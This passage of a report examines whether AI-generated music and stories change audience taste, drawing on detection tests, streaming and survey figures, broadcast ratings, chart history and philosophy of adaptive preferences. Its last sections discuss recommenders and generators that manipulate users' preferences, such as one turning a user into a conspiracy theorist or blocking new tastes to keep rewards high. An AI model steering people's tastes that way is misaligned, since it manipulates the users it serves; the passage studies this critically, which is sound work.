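If passing the test meant labelling all three songs correctly, this is worse than guessing. A person who tossed a coin for each song would get all three right one time in eight, or 12.5%, while only 3% passed. A simple explanation is that people assume a song is human unless something sounds wrong. Somebody who can't hear any difference and calls each song human with a probability of 80% would get all three right with a probability of

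$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.032$$

or about 3%. On this reading, the test shows that listeners are poor at detecting AI songs and that they start from the assumption that people made what they hear.

Telling people where a work came from changes how they respond. Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI* describes a peer-reviewed study by researchers at Stanford University and Reed College. In the study, people engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI than with music labelled as human-made, even when a human had composed the music, so the label itself seems to have reduced engagement.

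A penalty of this kind can make ratings misleading as a measure of taste. Let $u$ be the rating that listeners would give a song if they knew nothing about its origin, $d$ the number of stars it loses when they know that a model made it, and $k$ the share of listeners who know. The average rating is then

$$\bar{R} = u - k\,d$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that listeners who don't know a song is AI-generated give it an average rating $u$ of 4.0, that knowing lowers the rating by $d$ = 0.5, and that 20% of listeners know. The overall average is then 3.9. A year later, listeners like the sound a little more, so $u$ is 4.1, but better labelling means that 60% now know, and the average falls to 3.8. The service would see ratings of its AI songs fall even though listeners had come to like the sound more.

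The problem is smaller inside a generator's own app. Everybody who uses Suno knows that a model made the songs, so $k$ is 1 for every song and the penalty doesn't distort comparisons between them. The penalty could still change from year to year with public feeling about AI, which would raise or lower all the ratings together.

### Works becoming alike and tastes becoming alike

Researchers have repeatedly found that language models produce a narrow range of text. Their studies measure what models and their users write, not audience tastes, though people sometimes take the findings as evidence that tastes are narrowing too.

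Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) review much of this work in *Narrowing the Horizon*. They cite evidence that models' answers vary less than human writing or the results of a simple web search, and that models from different developers increasingly resemble one another. Studies most often trace the narrowing to post-training, when developers adapt a model that has learned from large collections of text, often by training it on human preferences. Other studies they cite find that people who use these models also produce more similar work.

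To measure variety, Peter and colleagues put 64 versions of a question about solutions to climate change to 29 models, 50 times each. They extracted the key terms from the answers and calculated the average distance in meaning between every pair of terms:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i<j} d(w_i, w_j)$$

Here $K$ is the number of terms, $w_i$ and $w_j$ are two of them, and $d$ is small when they mean similar things. A model that always answers "solar power" has a $\sigma$ of zero. They also tested a model trained specifically on climate questions, and concluded that specialised models can help preserve a wider range of topics.

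A researcher could apply the same formula to plots or melodies, and a falling $\sigma$ would show that stories or songs were becoming more alike. It wouldn't show anything about taste, because the formula doesn't use audience opinions. Novels could become nearly identical while readers still wanted different things.

Convergence in taste needs a measure based on choices. One simple measure is how often two people who see the same pair of works prefer the same one. If a share $p$ of the audience prefers the first work, two people chosen at random agree with probability

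$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

In the story experiment, readers preferred the AI story 67% of the time. If the split had been the same for every pair, two readers would have agreed 56% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Readers can therefore disagree often even when they clearly prefer AI stories on average. If exposure to generated stories were making readers' tastes more alike, agreement about new pairs of stories should rise over the years.

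If people come to like what they encounter, narrower production could narrow their taste. The evidence about models' output would then describe the supply side of this process, and the size of the effect would depend on how much of that output reaches people.

### How much AI-generated music people hear

Deezer introduced software to detect AI-generated music in January 2025 and has published figures on it since. By its count, fully AI-generated tracks made up 28% of daily uploads in September 2025. In June 2026 they exceeded half of all uploads on peak days, at around 90,000 tracks a day.

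AI-generated tracks make up a far smaller share of listening than of uploads. Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* reported that they accounted for about 0.5% of streams at the earlier date, and their share was 1–3% in 2026. Most of these streams had no human listener, because people upload tracks and have software play them to collect royalties. Deezer classed up to 70% of AI-track streams as fraudulent in its earlier figures and up to 85% for all of 2025.

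Excluding fraudulent streams, AI tracks may have made up as little as 0.15% of all streams in September 2025. If the 85% fraud rate also holds for 2026, that year's figure is 0.15–0.45%, so genuine listening may have tripled or not grown at all. At the 2026 rate, somebody who plays 25 songs a day, the average for the Spotify subscribers described in the last section, would hear between 14 and 41 AI songs a year.

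American figures from Luminate, a company that tracks entertainment data, are similar. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026) lists 14 AI recording artists who are probably among the most popular. Xania Monet, an R&B singer whose creator writes the words and uses Suno for the music, had about 117 million US streams by late February 2026. All 14 together had about 522 million, over periods of up to two years. Americans played 732.7 billion songs on audio services in the first half of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Latin and country surge in the US* (2026), so the 14 artists' total equals less than 0.1% of six months' listening. The list leaves out artists whom nobody has identified as AI.

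These low figures don't show that people dislike AI-generated music. Deezer removes the AI-generated tracks it detects from playlists and recommendations, and says this is why so few people hear them. *Spotify bans AI-generated artists from personalized recommendations with new label* (Shah, 2026) describes a similar rule that Spotify announced in August 2026. Artist profiles that don't represent a real person receive an "AI Persona" badge, and Spotify leaves their music out of its editorial playlists and personalised recommendations unless the listener follows the profile. Human musicians who use AI in their work don't receive the badge.

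Both policies reduce accidental exposure, which makes drift less likely among casual listeners. They also make the remaining audience harder to learn from, because the people who still hear an AI artist are mostly those who searched for the music or chose to follow the profile. These people will respond more warmly than a typical listener. A developer who trained on their responses could mistake a covariate shift, here a change in audience caused by the services' rules, for an improvement in the songs.

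The rise of the popular AI artists is equally hard to interpret. Schomer notes that their streams first surged in 2025, when better versions of Suno came out, but adds that recommendations and playlists may have driven the growth.

Many people hear AI-generated music without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports on more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026. Nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In an Ipsos survey published with this figure, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users would have an AI track while believing they had none. The groups may well differ, since people who switch services could be more adventurous listeners.

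One track is also very little exposure. If every song in a library of 1,000 had the same chance of being AI-generated, a chance of only about one in 1,200 would be enough for 57% of libraries to contain at least one. The finding therefore fits with the low share of streams, and suggests that AI-generated music is spread thinly over many listeners.

People who use a music generator directly may hear far more generated music than other listeners do, and streaming figures don't include what they play inside its app. Schomer reports that Suno and its competitor Udio are rebuilding their services so that people can create, share and stream music there. Under its agreements with record companies, Udio won't let users download what they make, and Suno will restrict downloads to paying subscribers. If hearing generated music changes anyone's taste, the effect should appear first among heavy users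 of these apps, and the companies that run the apps will hold most of the data needed to detect it.

### Is exposure making people warmer towards AI-generated music?

In Luminate's surveys, Americans' interest in AI-generated music fell as the music spread, whereas it should have risen if people simply came to like whatever they encountered more of. Luminate asked whether knowing that generative AI had produced music would make people more or less interested in listening to it. Schomer reports that net interest, the share more interested minus the share less interested, fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% at the end of the year.

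The decline is probably real but small. About 44% of Americans said at the end of 2025 that they would be less interested, which implies that about 24% would be more interested and a third were indifferent. The indifferent share had held steady since May, so the whole seven-point fall could come from 3.5% of people switching from more interested to less interested. With about 1,700 people in each survey, and assuming simple random samples, a rise or fall this large would happen by chance about once in a hundred times.

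The wording of the question matters more for taste, because respondents hear no music and only imagine songs they know a model made. Luminate didn't ask why their views had changed. In KIOS's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, Schomer suggests campaigns by musicians, general weariness of AI and young people's worries about jobs as reasons, none of which concerns how the songs sound. She also thinks people may feel deceived when they learn that a model made a song they had enjoyed. In that case, enjoying the song would lower their interest in AI music.

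Schomer writes that net interest fell most among the youngest respondents, from −6% to −16%. Each survey included fewer than 500 people in that group, and chance would produce a change of that size about 6% of the time. The evidence that interest fell more among the young than among everyone else is weaker still. Young respondents' comfort with particular uses of AI fell more sharply. For new songs in the style of a real artist, the percentage who were comfortable minus the percentage who were uncomfortable went from −6% to −27%.

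Later results also suggest that young people differ in their attitudes. In July 2026 Luminate published a survey on AI-assisted films, television, music, social media and games. Music Business Worldwide reports that those aged 13 to 17 were more interested than put off in every medium, and that the gap between them and people aged 18 to 24 reached 58 points for films and shows with AI-written scripts. The earlier survey had grouped these ages together. Teenagers might be warming to AI works because they grow up with them, or they might know less about the disputes over artists' pay. Deezer's researchers had looked for a generational effect a year earlier, and one of them, Moussallam, told Michigan Public (2025) that young people had not so far switched to AI-generated music.

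The second Ipsos survey for Deezer, published in November 2026, found that people had become both more familiar with AI-generated music and more sceptical of it. Across the eight countries, the share of people who said they had never listened to fully AI-generated music fell by seven points in a year, to 32%. The share of streaming users who said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity also fell, from 66% to 61%. In the United States, 37% called AI a valuable tool for musicians, down 17 points from 2025.

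However, the share of streaming users who would like to filter out fully AI-generated music fell from 45% to 41% in a year. Another question found that 43% would skip such music without listening (Music Week, 2026), while 61% would try it once. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least a few people gave both answers. Such loosely held opinions are a poor guide to whether people would enjoy a song they happened to hear.

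Comparisons between countries seem to give more support to the idea that exposure increases liking. In Brazil, 63% believed they had listened to AI-generated music, more than in any other country in the survey, and 61% thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% overall. Japan had the largest share of people who said they had never heard any, at 46%. But Brazilians may listen to more AI-generated music because they already think well of it. People who dislike the idea of AI-generated music may also be less willing to believe they have heard any, particularly when so few can recognise it.

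None of these surveys measures whether people have come to like the sound of generated music, because every question names AI. Finding out would require a study that follows the same people for a year or more and randomly assigns some of them to hear a larger share of AI-generated songs. At the start and end, participants would choose between unfamiliar human and AI songs without labels, and separately say how they feel about AI in music. If exposure changes taste, the people who heard more AI songs should choose them more often in the unlabeled comparison. They might do so even if they still said, in a survey like Ipsos's, that they want AI music filtered out.

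## Broadcast ratings, music charts and the culture-industry critique

Broadcasters and record companies used audience response to decide what to make long before generative models existed. American television networks renewed or cancelled programmes based on their ratings, and shops and radio stations chose records based on their chart positions. These are slower versions of the feedback loop between a generative model and its audience. They also prompted the well-known criticism that the entertainment industry creates the demand it claims to serve.

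### How television ratings worked

A programme's rating is the percentage of homes with a television that are watching it. Its share is the percentage among homes with a set switched on. *Broadcast Programming* (Greer, 1977) reproduces a local report from November 1976 in which the sitcom *Happy Days* had a rating of 31 and a share of 47, so about two-thirds of homes with a television had a set on. *Audience Ratings* (Beville, 1988) compares the main ways of collecting such figures, including telephone calls, viewing diaries and meters.

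Paul Klein, who had run the ratings department at the NBC network, complained in a 1971 essay that Greer reprints that the ratings didn't show whether anybody enjoyed a programme. He thought they measured very accurately which channel a set was on, but compared using them to measuring schoolboys' height to find out their weight. The ratings also counted each home once, however many people lived there.

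Networks acted on these numbers quickly. By January 1970, according to the journalist Les Brown, quoted by Greer, eight programmes that had started the previous September were off the air or had notice of cancellation, and 31 others were in danger. Replacement shows had three or four weeks to prove themselves.

Around 1971 the television networks began to give more weight to the viewers advertisers wanted, who were young adults in big cities. They dropped *Mayberry R.F.D.*, a top-ten comedy set in a small town, because too many of its viewers couldn't afford the advertised products. An article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation describes how ABC published research showing that young people were better customers, and CBS answered with research favouring viewers aged 25 to 64.

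This changed the weights $w_i$ in the opening formula for the average rating. Klein pointed out that small-town families would now have to choose among three programmes made for city people. The networks had stopped counting many of the people who liked rural comedy, but somebody who inferred taste from the schedules would wrongly conclude that Americans had lost interest in it.

### Why channels copy one another

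In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner published a model of radio that explains why competing stations often broadcast the same type of programme. In the model, each listener wants one type of programme and switches off if it isn't available. Stations offering the same type share its audience equally, and each station wants as many listeners as it can get.

Suppose that 70% of an audience wants comedy, 18% wants drama and 12% wants classical music. The table shows the percentage of the audience each new channel would get from each choice if the existing channels don't change.

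| New channel | Comedy | Drama | Music | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 | Comedy |
| Second | 35.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 | Comedy |
| Third | 23.3 | 18.0 | 12.0 | Comedy |
| Fourth | 17.5 | 18.0 | 12.0 | Drama |
| Fifth | 17.5 | 9.0 | 12.0 | Comedy |
| Sixth | 14.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | Comedy |
| Seventh | 11.7 | 9.0 | 12.0 | Music |

With three separately owned channels, all three show comedy and 30% of people get nothing they want. A single owner of all three would do better to offer one of each type of program and reach everybody.

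Klein disagreed that people switch off. In his theory of the "least objectionable program", a family first decides to watch television, then turns the dial until it finds the program that bothers everyone least. If all the drama and music lovers in the example would rather watch comedy than nothing, more channels show comedy before one offers something else. Drama now appears with the sixth channel and music with the eighth. A single owner of all the channels would have no reason to offer either, because comedy already attracts everybody.

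Klein's best evidence was that the number of sets in use hardly changed from week to week. Even the first showing of *The Bridge on the River Kwai* raised it by only five points. On a night when all three networks showed public-affairs programmes, the genre drew its largest audience in years, but very few people watched the repeats. Many of the original viewers apparently watched because nothing else was on.

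Network viewing in New York also fell by 14% that night. This counts against the theory, because some people did switch off when they disliked everything on offer. Klein was an insider writing for a popular magazine, and he had no measurements of what people liked. But his account of viewers who complain every night about programmes they watch every night is still a problem for the view that exposure reliably produces liking.

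Fitzwilson and Seagren's *Getting an IPG* compares Klein's theory with the work of the British researchers Barwise and Ehrenberg, who argued that television is largely an unsegmented medium where general-purpose broadcasters dominate. If different programmes have much the same audience, viewing records contain little information about individual viewers' tastes.

### Cable and subscription

Cable television supplied more channels, which should help minority tastes. An article in The New York Review of Books predicted that with 36 channels showing soap operas, at least one would try ballet. The model gives the same result if the 36 channels split the whole audience equally. A new channel would then draw more viewers with ballet than with another soap opera, as long as more than about 2.7% of viewers wanted ballet.

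Subscription changed the incentive differently, by letting a channel earn more from viewers who care more about its programs. Suppose advertisers pay $2 a month per viewer, and there are 100 viewers and three comedy channels. In Steiner's model, a fourth comedy channel would earn $35 a month and a music channel funded by advertising would earn $24. But if three of the twelve music lovers pay $15 a month, a subscription music channel would earn $45. A channel like HBO, which began selling subscriptions in 1972, could therefore prosper with an audience far too small for a network.

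When channels devoted to news, sport or music appeared, many viewers left the big networks for them. The simplest explanation is that they had long wanted such programmes, but some may have acquired the taste only after the channels arrived. Viewing figures can't distinguish the two groups.

### What the 1991 charts revealed

For 30 years the American trade magazine *Billboard* based its album chart on reports from shop staff. In May 1991 it switched to sales figures that the company SoundScan collected from bar-code scans at the till. *Billboard Redefines What's a Hit Record* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that *No Fences*, a nine-month-old album by the country singer Garth Brooks, jumped from number 26 to number 4 in a week, while an album by the alternative rock band Fishbone fell from 49 to 182.

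Listeners' tastes had not changed that week. A *Billboard* executive explained that clerks had often reported country albums only on a separate country sheet, which lowered the albums' positions on the main chart. The executive thought the same might have happened to R&B, rap and classical music. Record companies had also offered shops gifts, from television sets to holidays, to make new releases appear to be selling faster.

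The new chart had its own biases. At first it covered about 40% of sales, mostly from large chains, and left out the independent shops that stocked many new artists. Critics also said it drew too heavily on the Midwest, where country sells well, so some of Brooks's jump may have come from the new chart's bias rather than from correcting the old chart's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), SoundScan's coverage grew from about 2,300 chain stores, plus a wholesaler that supplied mass merchandisers, to about 9,000 outlets by December.

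The biggest surprise, according to Radio X (2021), was how well older albums sold. Sampling can't explain this; retailers had left those albums off the lists they sent to *Billboard*. People had kept buying records that the charts ignored and the industry had mostly stopped promoting.

The old method also showed even the most successful albums entering the chart low and climbing steadily, which the Los Angeles Times (2001) calls an "artificial horse race". In the scanned data, albums by established artists had their biggest sales at the start, or "opened like movies", as The Ringer (2021) puts it. A psychologist looking at the earlier charts could have mistaken the slow climb for listeners acquiring a taste through repeated exposure.

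These errors mattered because shops and radio stations used the chart to decide what to stock and play. An underreported genre got less exposure, which would have lowered its real sales too. The developer of a generative model faces the same risk if its ratings leave out part of the audience, since each new version will cater a little less to the people left out.

### Music Lab: when people can see what is popular

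In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how much displayed popularity changes people's choices. They built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

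The researchers split this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. Because the split was random, tastes were similar across the worlds, so any large difference between their hits must have come from participants influencing one another.

The researchers measured this unpredictability by comparing a song's market share in every pair of worlds:

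$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|$$

Here $m_{i,j}$ is the share of downloads in world $j$ that went to song $i$, and 28 is the number of pairs of worlds. A song with the same share in every world scores zero. The average score over all songs was higher when participants could see the download counts than when they chose independently. Popular songs also became more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, in all eight worlds.

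Both effects grew in a second experiment, in which the website listed songs in order of popularity instead of in a grid arranged at random for each participant. That change made the counts more noticeable, but it also put the most popular songs at the top of the page, so position may explain part of the increase. The first experiment is therefore cleaner evidence that the counts themselves matter. Salganik and Watts (2009) report similar results with a different pool of participants.

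Popularity had a limited effect, since the songs people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment in which the researchers showed 12,207 participants download counts that made unpopular songs look popular and popular songs look unpopular. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

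These experiments studied choice, and each person took part only once, so the experiments can't show whether anyone's taste changed. They do show that the same tastes can produce different hits, so a difference between two charts is weak evidence that people's tastes differ.

### Have popular songs become simpler?

If audiences and the music industry have been pushing each other towards easy works, popular songs should have become simpler. In *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody based on U.S. charts*, Hamilton and Pearce (2024) transcribed the main melodies of 366 songs, taking the top five American songs of each year from 1950. They found sharp changes around 1975 and 2000, and a less certain one around 1996.

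| Average melody | 1950–1974 | 1975–1999 | 2000–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step between notes, in semitones | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Notes per second | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Notes per bar | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

Pitches and rhythms also became more predictable. Recent melodies move in smaller steps but contain more notes, so whether songs have become simpler depends on the feature measured.

The timing is also in dispute. An earlier study by Matthias Mauch and colleagues analysed the sound and harmony of over 15,000 recordings and placed the turning points in 1966, 1983 and 1991. Hamilton and Pearce suggest that melody may change at different times from harmony, and that a new genre may spend years in the lower part of the chart before reaching the top five. The change in *Billboard*'s method could also explain some of the apparent shift in 1991. Mauch and colleagues linked that shift to the rise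 of hip-hop, a genre that shops may have underreported, and the singles chart adopted SoundScan data soon after the album chart.

Lyrics also seem to have become simpler. *Song lyrics have become simpler and more repetitive* (Parada-Cabaleiro, Mayerl and colleagues, 2024) analysed 353,320 English lyrics from 1970 to 2020 and found less varied vocabulary and more repetition. An *Author Correction* later revised passages about vocabulary and song structure in particular genres, so those details need more caution than the overall trend. The sample may also exaggerate the trend because it includes only songs that users of the music site Last.fm have played and whose lyrics someone has added to the website Genius. Forgettable songs are less likely to meet both conditions if they date from the early 1970s than if they are recent.

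*Why are song lyrics becoming simpler?* (Varnum, Krems and colleagues, 2021) analysed 14,661 songs from 1958 to 2016 and found that charting lyrics were simpler in years when the industry released more new songs. People faced with more choices may choose songs that are easier to take in. If so, the charts could become simpler even if no one's taste changed. Many other things changed over those six decades, however, and could also explain the correlation.

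### The argument that industry creates its own demand

In *The Culture Industry*, the German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer (1944) argue that film and radio companies can't defend their output by saying they give people what they want, because the industry has shaped what people want. They describe a "circle of manipulation and retroactive need", in which the public's approval is part of the system.

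Adorno's *On Popular Music* (1941) describes how popular songs become standardised. When a song succeeds, hundreds of others imitate it, and the most successful patterns become standards. Once a few large companies control the business, they enforce these standards and exclude songs that break them. The companies then promote songs by "plugging" them, or repeating them constantly, until people recognise them and come to accept them because they are familiar. Each song needs one distinctive feature so that people remember it, but is otherwise interchangeable with the rest.

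This argument, made more than 80 years earlier, is close to the theory of models and tastes that evolve together. Producers copy what people picked, and people get used to what is produced. Adorno also allowed that some of the original wishes came from the public and that standardised production reinforced them. In this report's terms, that part of the argument describes drift, which doesn't require anyone to plan a change in taste. Plugging is deliberate, but a publisher who plugs a song mainly wants to sell that song. It would be steering only if the publisher plugged it to make later songs easier to sell.

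### Gans's reply

The American sociologist Herbert Gans argued that society contains several "taste cultures" rather than a single passive mass. ReviseSociology's *Herbert J. Gans* (2022) lists among them high, upper-middle, lower-middle and low culture, and others based on age and ethnicity. Gans considered them of equal worth and thought people had a right to the culture they preferred. Hachette Book Group's *Popular Culture and High Culture* says that 25 years after the book first appeared, he still found large differences, for example between the choices of Ivy League graduates and people who had only finished high school.

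Other researchers studied what audiences do with popular works. Publishers produced romance novels to a formula, but the American readers described in Janice Radway's 1984 book were hardly passive. They shared advice about which novels to avoid and used reading to claim time for themselves.

Differences between groups don't settle the argument, because Adorno and Horkheimer had an explanation for them. They believed that companies sort consumers into types and supply each type with its own products, so that nobody escapes. Gans would need to show that the groups' tastes came first. Gans (1985) links taste cultures to social class but explicitly leaves aside possible mismatches between taste cultures and what people need or demand.

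The 1991 charts partly support him. People bought three million copies of Brooks's album while it ranked mostly in the twenties on the most influential chart, and they kept buying old records whose sales shops didn't bother to report. This looks like selection by the audience, but country radio had promoted Brooks heavily and the old records had once been publicized too, so the industry had influenced both groups of buyers.

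### Which parts can be tested

Adorno thought that plugging could make a hit of almost any song that met a few minimum requirements, if publishers, bands, radio and films worked together. This claim is testable, and the Music Lab experiment suggests that popularity can be partly manufactured but that a song's appeal still matters. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger outside the experiment, where there is marketing and press attention, so Adorno's claim could be closer to the truth in real markets than in the experiment.

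Adorno said that standardisation, rather than simplicity, separated popular music from serious music, and noted that early Viennese classical pieces are rhythmically simpler than ordinary jazz arrangements. Studies of simplicity therefore mostly don't test his claim. A better test would replace one passage in a hit with a passage from another hit, do the same with two serious works, and ask listeners which versions sounded wrong. If he was right, listeners should notice the change much less often in the hits.

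Adorno's claim about ownership is also testable. He expected concentrated ownership to freeze popular music into one pattern. Steiner's model gives a reason to doubt this, because in it competing stations copy one another while a single owner offers variety. Adorno's prediction fits better with Klein's account of viewers, who will accept something they don't much like.

The claim that audiences don't really want what they enjoy is much harder to test. *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination* describes Adorno's disagreement with colleagues on an American radio research project over listeners' "spontaneous" reactions, which he thought standardised culture had already shaped. On that view, a survey in which listeners complain about a song would support him, but one in which they say they love it would not count against him, because the industry taught them to say so. An experiment could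 compare people who had heard more and less popular music, but nobody could find a comparable society that had never had a music industry. Even if the industry did create a taste, calling it false would be a further value judgement.

### How retraining a model differs

The ratings and charts show clearly that a measure of audience response can change what gets made. The evidence that it changed what people liked is much weaker. In the clearest cases, the networks changed whose viewing counted or *Billboard* changed how it compiled its charts. Supply or apparent popularity then changed, but taste probably did not.

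A generative model could run this feedback loop much faster than broadcasting did, because a developer can retrain it every week, while networks planned their schedules by the year. Taste would drift less than 52 times as fast, though, because people need time to get used to what they are given. In the earlier example of demanding stories, yearly retraining covers about 94% of the distance to the stable point in three years. If the developer retrains weekly and readers' taste moves a tenth of the way towards its new level each week, the same change takes about 44 weeks, which is three or four times as fast.

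A model also gets more precise feedback from its audience than a network got from ratings. Ratings showed that a programme had lost viewers, but not whether they disliked the ending or the lead actor. Writers had to guess, and their guesses reflected their own tastes and whatever else they had been reading. Adorno noted that in 1941 the industry had mechanised only the promotion of songs, while composing them remained at a "handicraft stage". Composers brought in material from outside the feedback loop, much as reference data does in retraining. A generator that learns mainly from ratings loses this source of variety unless its developer replaces it.

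Scarcity would matter less for a generator than for Steiner's channels, which copied one another because each could show only one programme at a time. A generator could write a drama for the 18% and a piece of music for the 12% at little extra cost. This advantage disappears if the developer trains the generator on a single preference model for everyone. That model would score comedy highest because most people prefer it, and a generator that maximised the score would give everyone comedy, as the first three channels did.

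## When a change of taste is a harm

Adorno thought the entertainment industry had taught people to enjoy the wrong things. But teachers, critics and original artists also teach people to enjoy new things, and few people object. Anyone who claims that a generator harmed its audience therefore has to show more than that it changed their tastes.

Imagine two readers who each use a poetry generator for a year. Ruth starts the year liking simple verse. The generator gives her slightly harder poems each month, and by December she enjoys difficult poetry and finds her old favourites thin. Martin starts the year enjoying difficult poetry. The generator gives him slightly simpler poems each month, and by December he likes those and has no patience with difficult ones. Many people would say the generator helped Ruth and harmed Martin, yet both end the year happy with what they read, and both have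 lost a pleasure they used to have.

### Taste before and taste after

Judged by their January tastes, Ruth's later poems were too hard and Martin's were too easy, so this standard counts both changes as bad. It protects Martin, but no poetry teacher could meet it. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul on experiences that transform what people know and who they are, and warn that holding people to their present values may prevent such experiences.

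Both changes were good by the readers' December tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar standard from Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, under which a nudge is legitimate if people afterwards judge themselves better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that manipulation could also produce that judgement, and proposes that people should approve both before and after. Ruth's change meets his condition and Martin's doesn't if, in January, she wanted harder poems and he didn't want simpler ones. The condition is less helpful for readers who had no opinion in January.

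*Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016), a chapter from a book first published in 1983, explains why later approval may not be enough to justify a change of taste. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If all that matters is satisfying wants, keeping the grapes from him does no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him. Elster calls wants that adjust to what is available adaptive preferences. Similarly, if the generator stopped offering Martin difficult poems and he then lost interest in them, the company couldn't defend its choice by saying that he never asks for any.

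Martin's case differs somewhat from the fox's. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, adaptation is an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something unattainable. Martin could have found difficult poems in any library, and he lost his taste for them through lack of practice. Elster's objection still applies, because the company would be justifying its choice by a preference that the choice itself had produced.

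Adapting isn't always bad. A listener who can no longer hear high notes and comes to love the cello has adapted well. *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) argues that people who deliberately reshape their own desires end up with coherent preferences, unlike the fox in the fable of the sour grapes. But *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003) points out that people can also damage their own autonomy, for instance by deliberately resigning themselves to oppression. So whether a change is acceptable doesn't depend only on whether people made it themselves or others caused it.

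### The taste a reader would have had anyway

A developer could instead judge the poems by the taste each reader would have had without the generator. This standard allows for people's tastes changing as they get older or make new friends. But if Ruth would otherwise have kept liking simple verse, the standard counts against teaching her to enjoy anything else.

Martin's taste could also have changed without the generator. He might have spent his evenings watching short videos and lost patience with poetry even sooner. A generator that matched the taste he would have had without it would then give him simpler and simpler poems, even if he would have welcomed help in keeping up with difficult ones. Comparing someone's taste with what it would have been without a generator helps measure how much the generator changed them, but it doesn't show whether the change was good.

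### The same standards as training objectives

Carroll and colleagues turn these standards into objectives that a developer could give a system. They define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process as

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible states of the world, such as what a reader has read so far. $A$ is the set of actions, here the poems the generator could write. $\Theta$ is the set of states of mind the reader could have, including tastes, beliefs and moods. $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ and taste $\theta$ to state $s'$ and taste $\theta'$. $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is how highly a reader with taste $\theta$ rates that step.

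An ordinary decision process has a single reward function, so the best policy is the one that earns the most reward. When a model can change a reader's tastes, different tastes can favour different policies. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by every taste the reader could come to have. A developer then has to decide whether to judge policies by Martin's tastes in January or in December.

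They compare eight ways to decide whether a change of taste is a harm. The table applies them to ten poems for Ruth or Martin, using invented ratings. With the original taste, the reader gives three stars to the old kind of poem and one to the new kind. With the new taste, the reader gives one star to the old kind and five to the new. A single poem of the new kind changes the reader's taste permanently, though real tastes change much more slowly. Without the generator, the reader would read ten poems of the old kind and keep the original taste.

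| Objective | Taste that judges the poems | Ten old | Ten new | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The original taste | 30 | 10 | Old |
| Final reward | The taste after the last poem | 30 | 50 | New |
| Real-time reward | The taste at the time of each poem | 30 | 46 | New |
| Natural shifts reward | The taste the reader would have had by then without the generator | 30 | 10 | Old |
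| Constrained real-time reward | The taste at the time, provided it develops as it would have without the generator | 30 | Fails | Old |
| Myopic reward | The present taste, counting only the next poem | 3 | 1 | Old |
| Privileged reward | A taste the developer selects | 30 or 10 | 10 or 50 | Depends on the taste selected |
| ParetoUD | Every possible taste, none of which may prefer life without the generator | Passes | Fails | Old |

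The ratings are the same for both readers, although "old" means simple poems for Ruth and difficult ones for Martin. Real-time and final reward therefore lead Ruth to love difficult poetry and Martin to stop loving it. Five of the other objectives preserve Martin's taste, but they never give Ruth a difficult poem. Privileged reward can treat the two readers differently only if the developer has already decided that a taste for difficult poetry is better, which is the point in dispute.

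Carroll and colleagues make the same argument with a pair of examples whose numbers are identical. One is the recommender described earlier that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI trainer nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired and wants to be left alone, and once she gets going she is glad of it. Many people would want the system to influence Diana but not Bob, and no rule that uses only the ratings and the transitions can produce both answers. (Some would say that the trainer should leave Diana alone too.)

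The cautious objectives can also do unexpected harm. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is miserable, because that is the life he originally wanted. Natural shifts reward and myopic reward lead to the same result.

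Maximising initial reward can also give a system an incentive to prevent new tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whatever task they do. If a player at first likes only delivering finished dishes, an assistant that maximises initial reward has an incentive to stop the player from picking up an onion, in case they come to like that job. Similarly, a poetry generator could avoid writing Ruth a sonnet because she might come to like them.

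Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, requires a policy to be at least as good as the system doing nothing, by the standard of every taste a person could have. It also rules out any policy that could be improved by one taste's standard without becoming worse by another's. It would allow influence that the person would welcome whichever of those tastes they had. But in many situations only doing nothing meets these requirements, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

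### What readers want to enjoy

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones without learning what people want their preferences to be. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out on good food. Somebody else may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, without necessarily wanting to lose the taste, since people are often content to keep their guilty pleasures.

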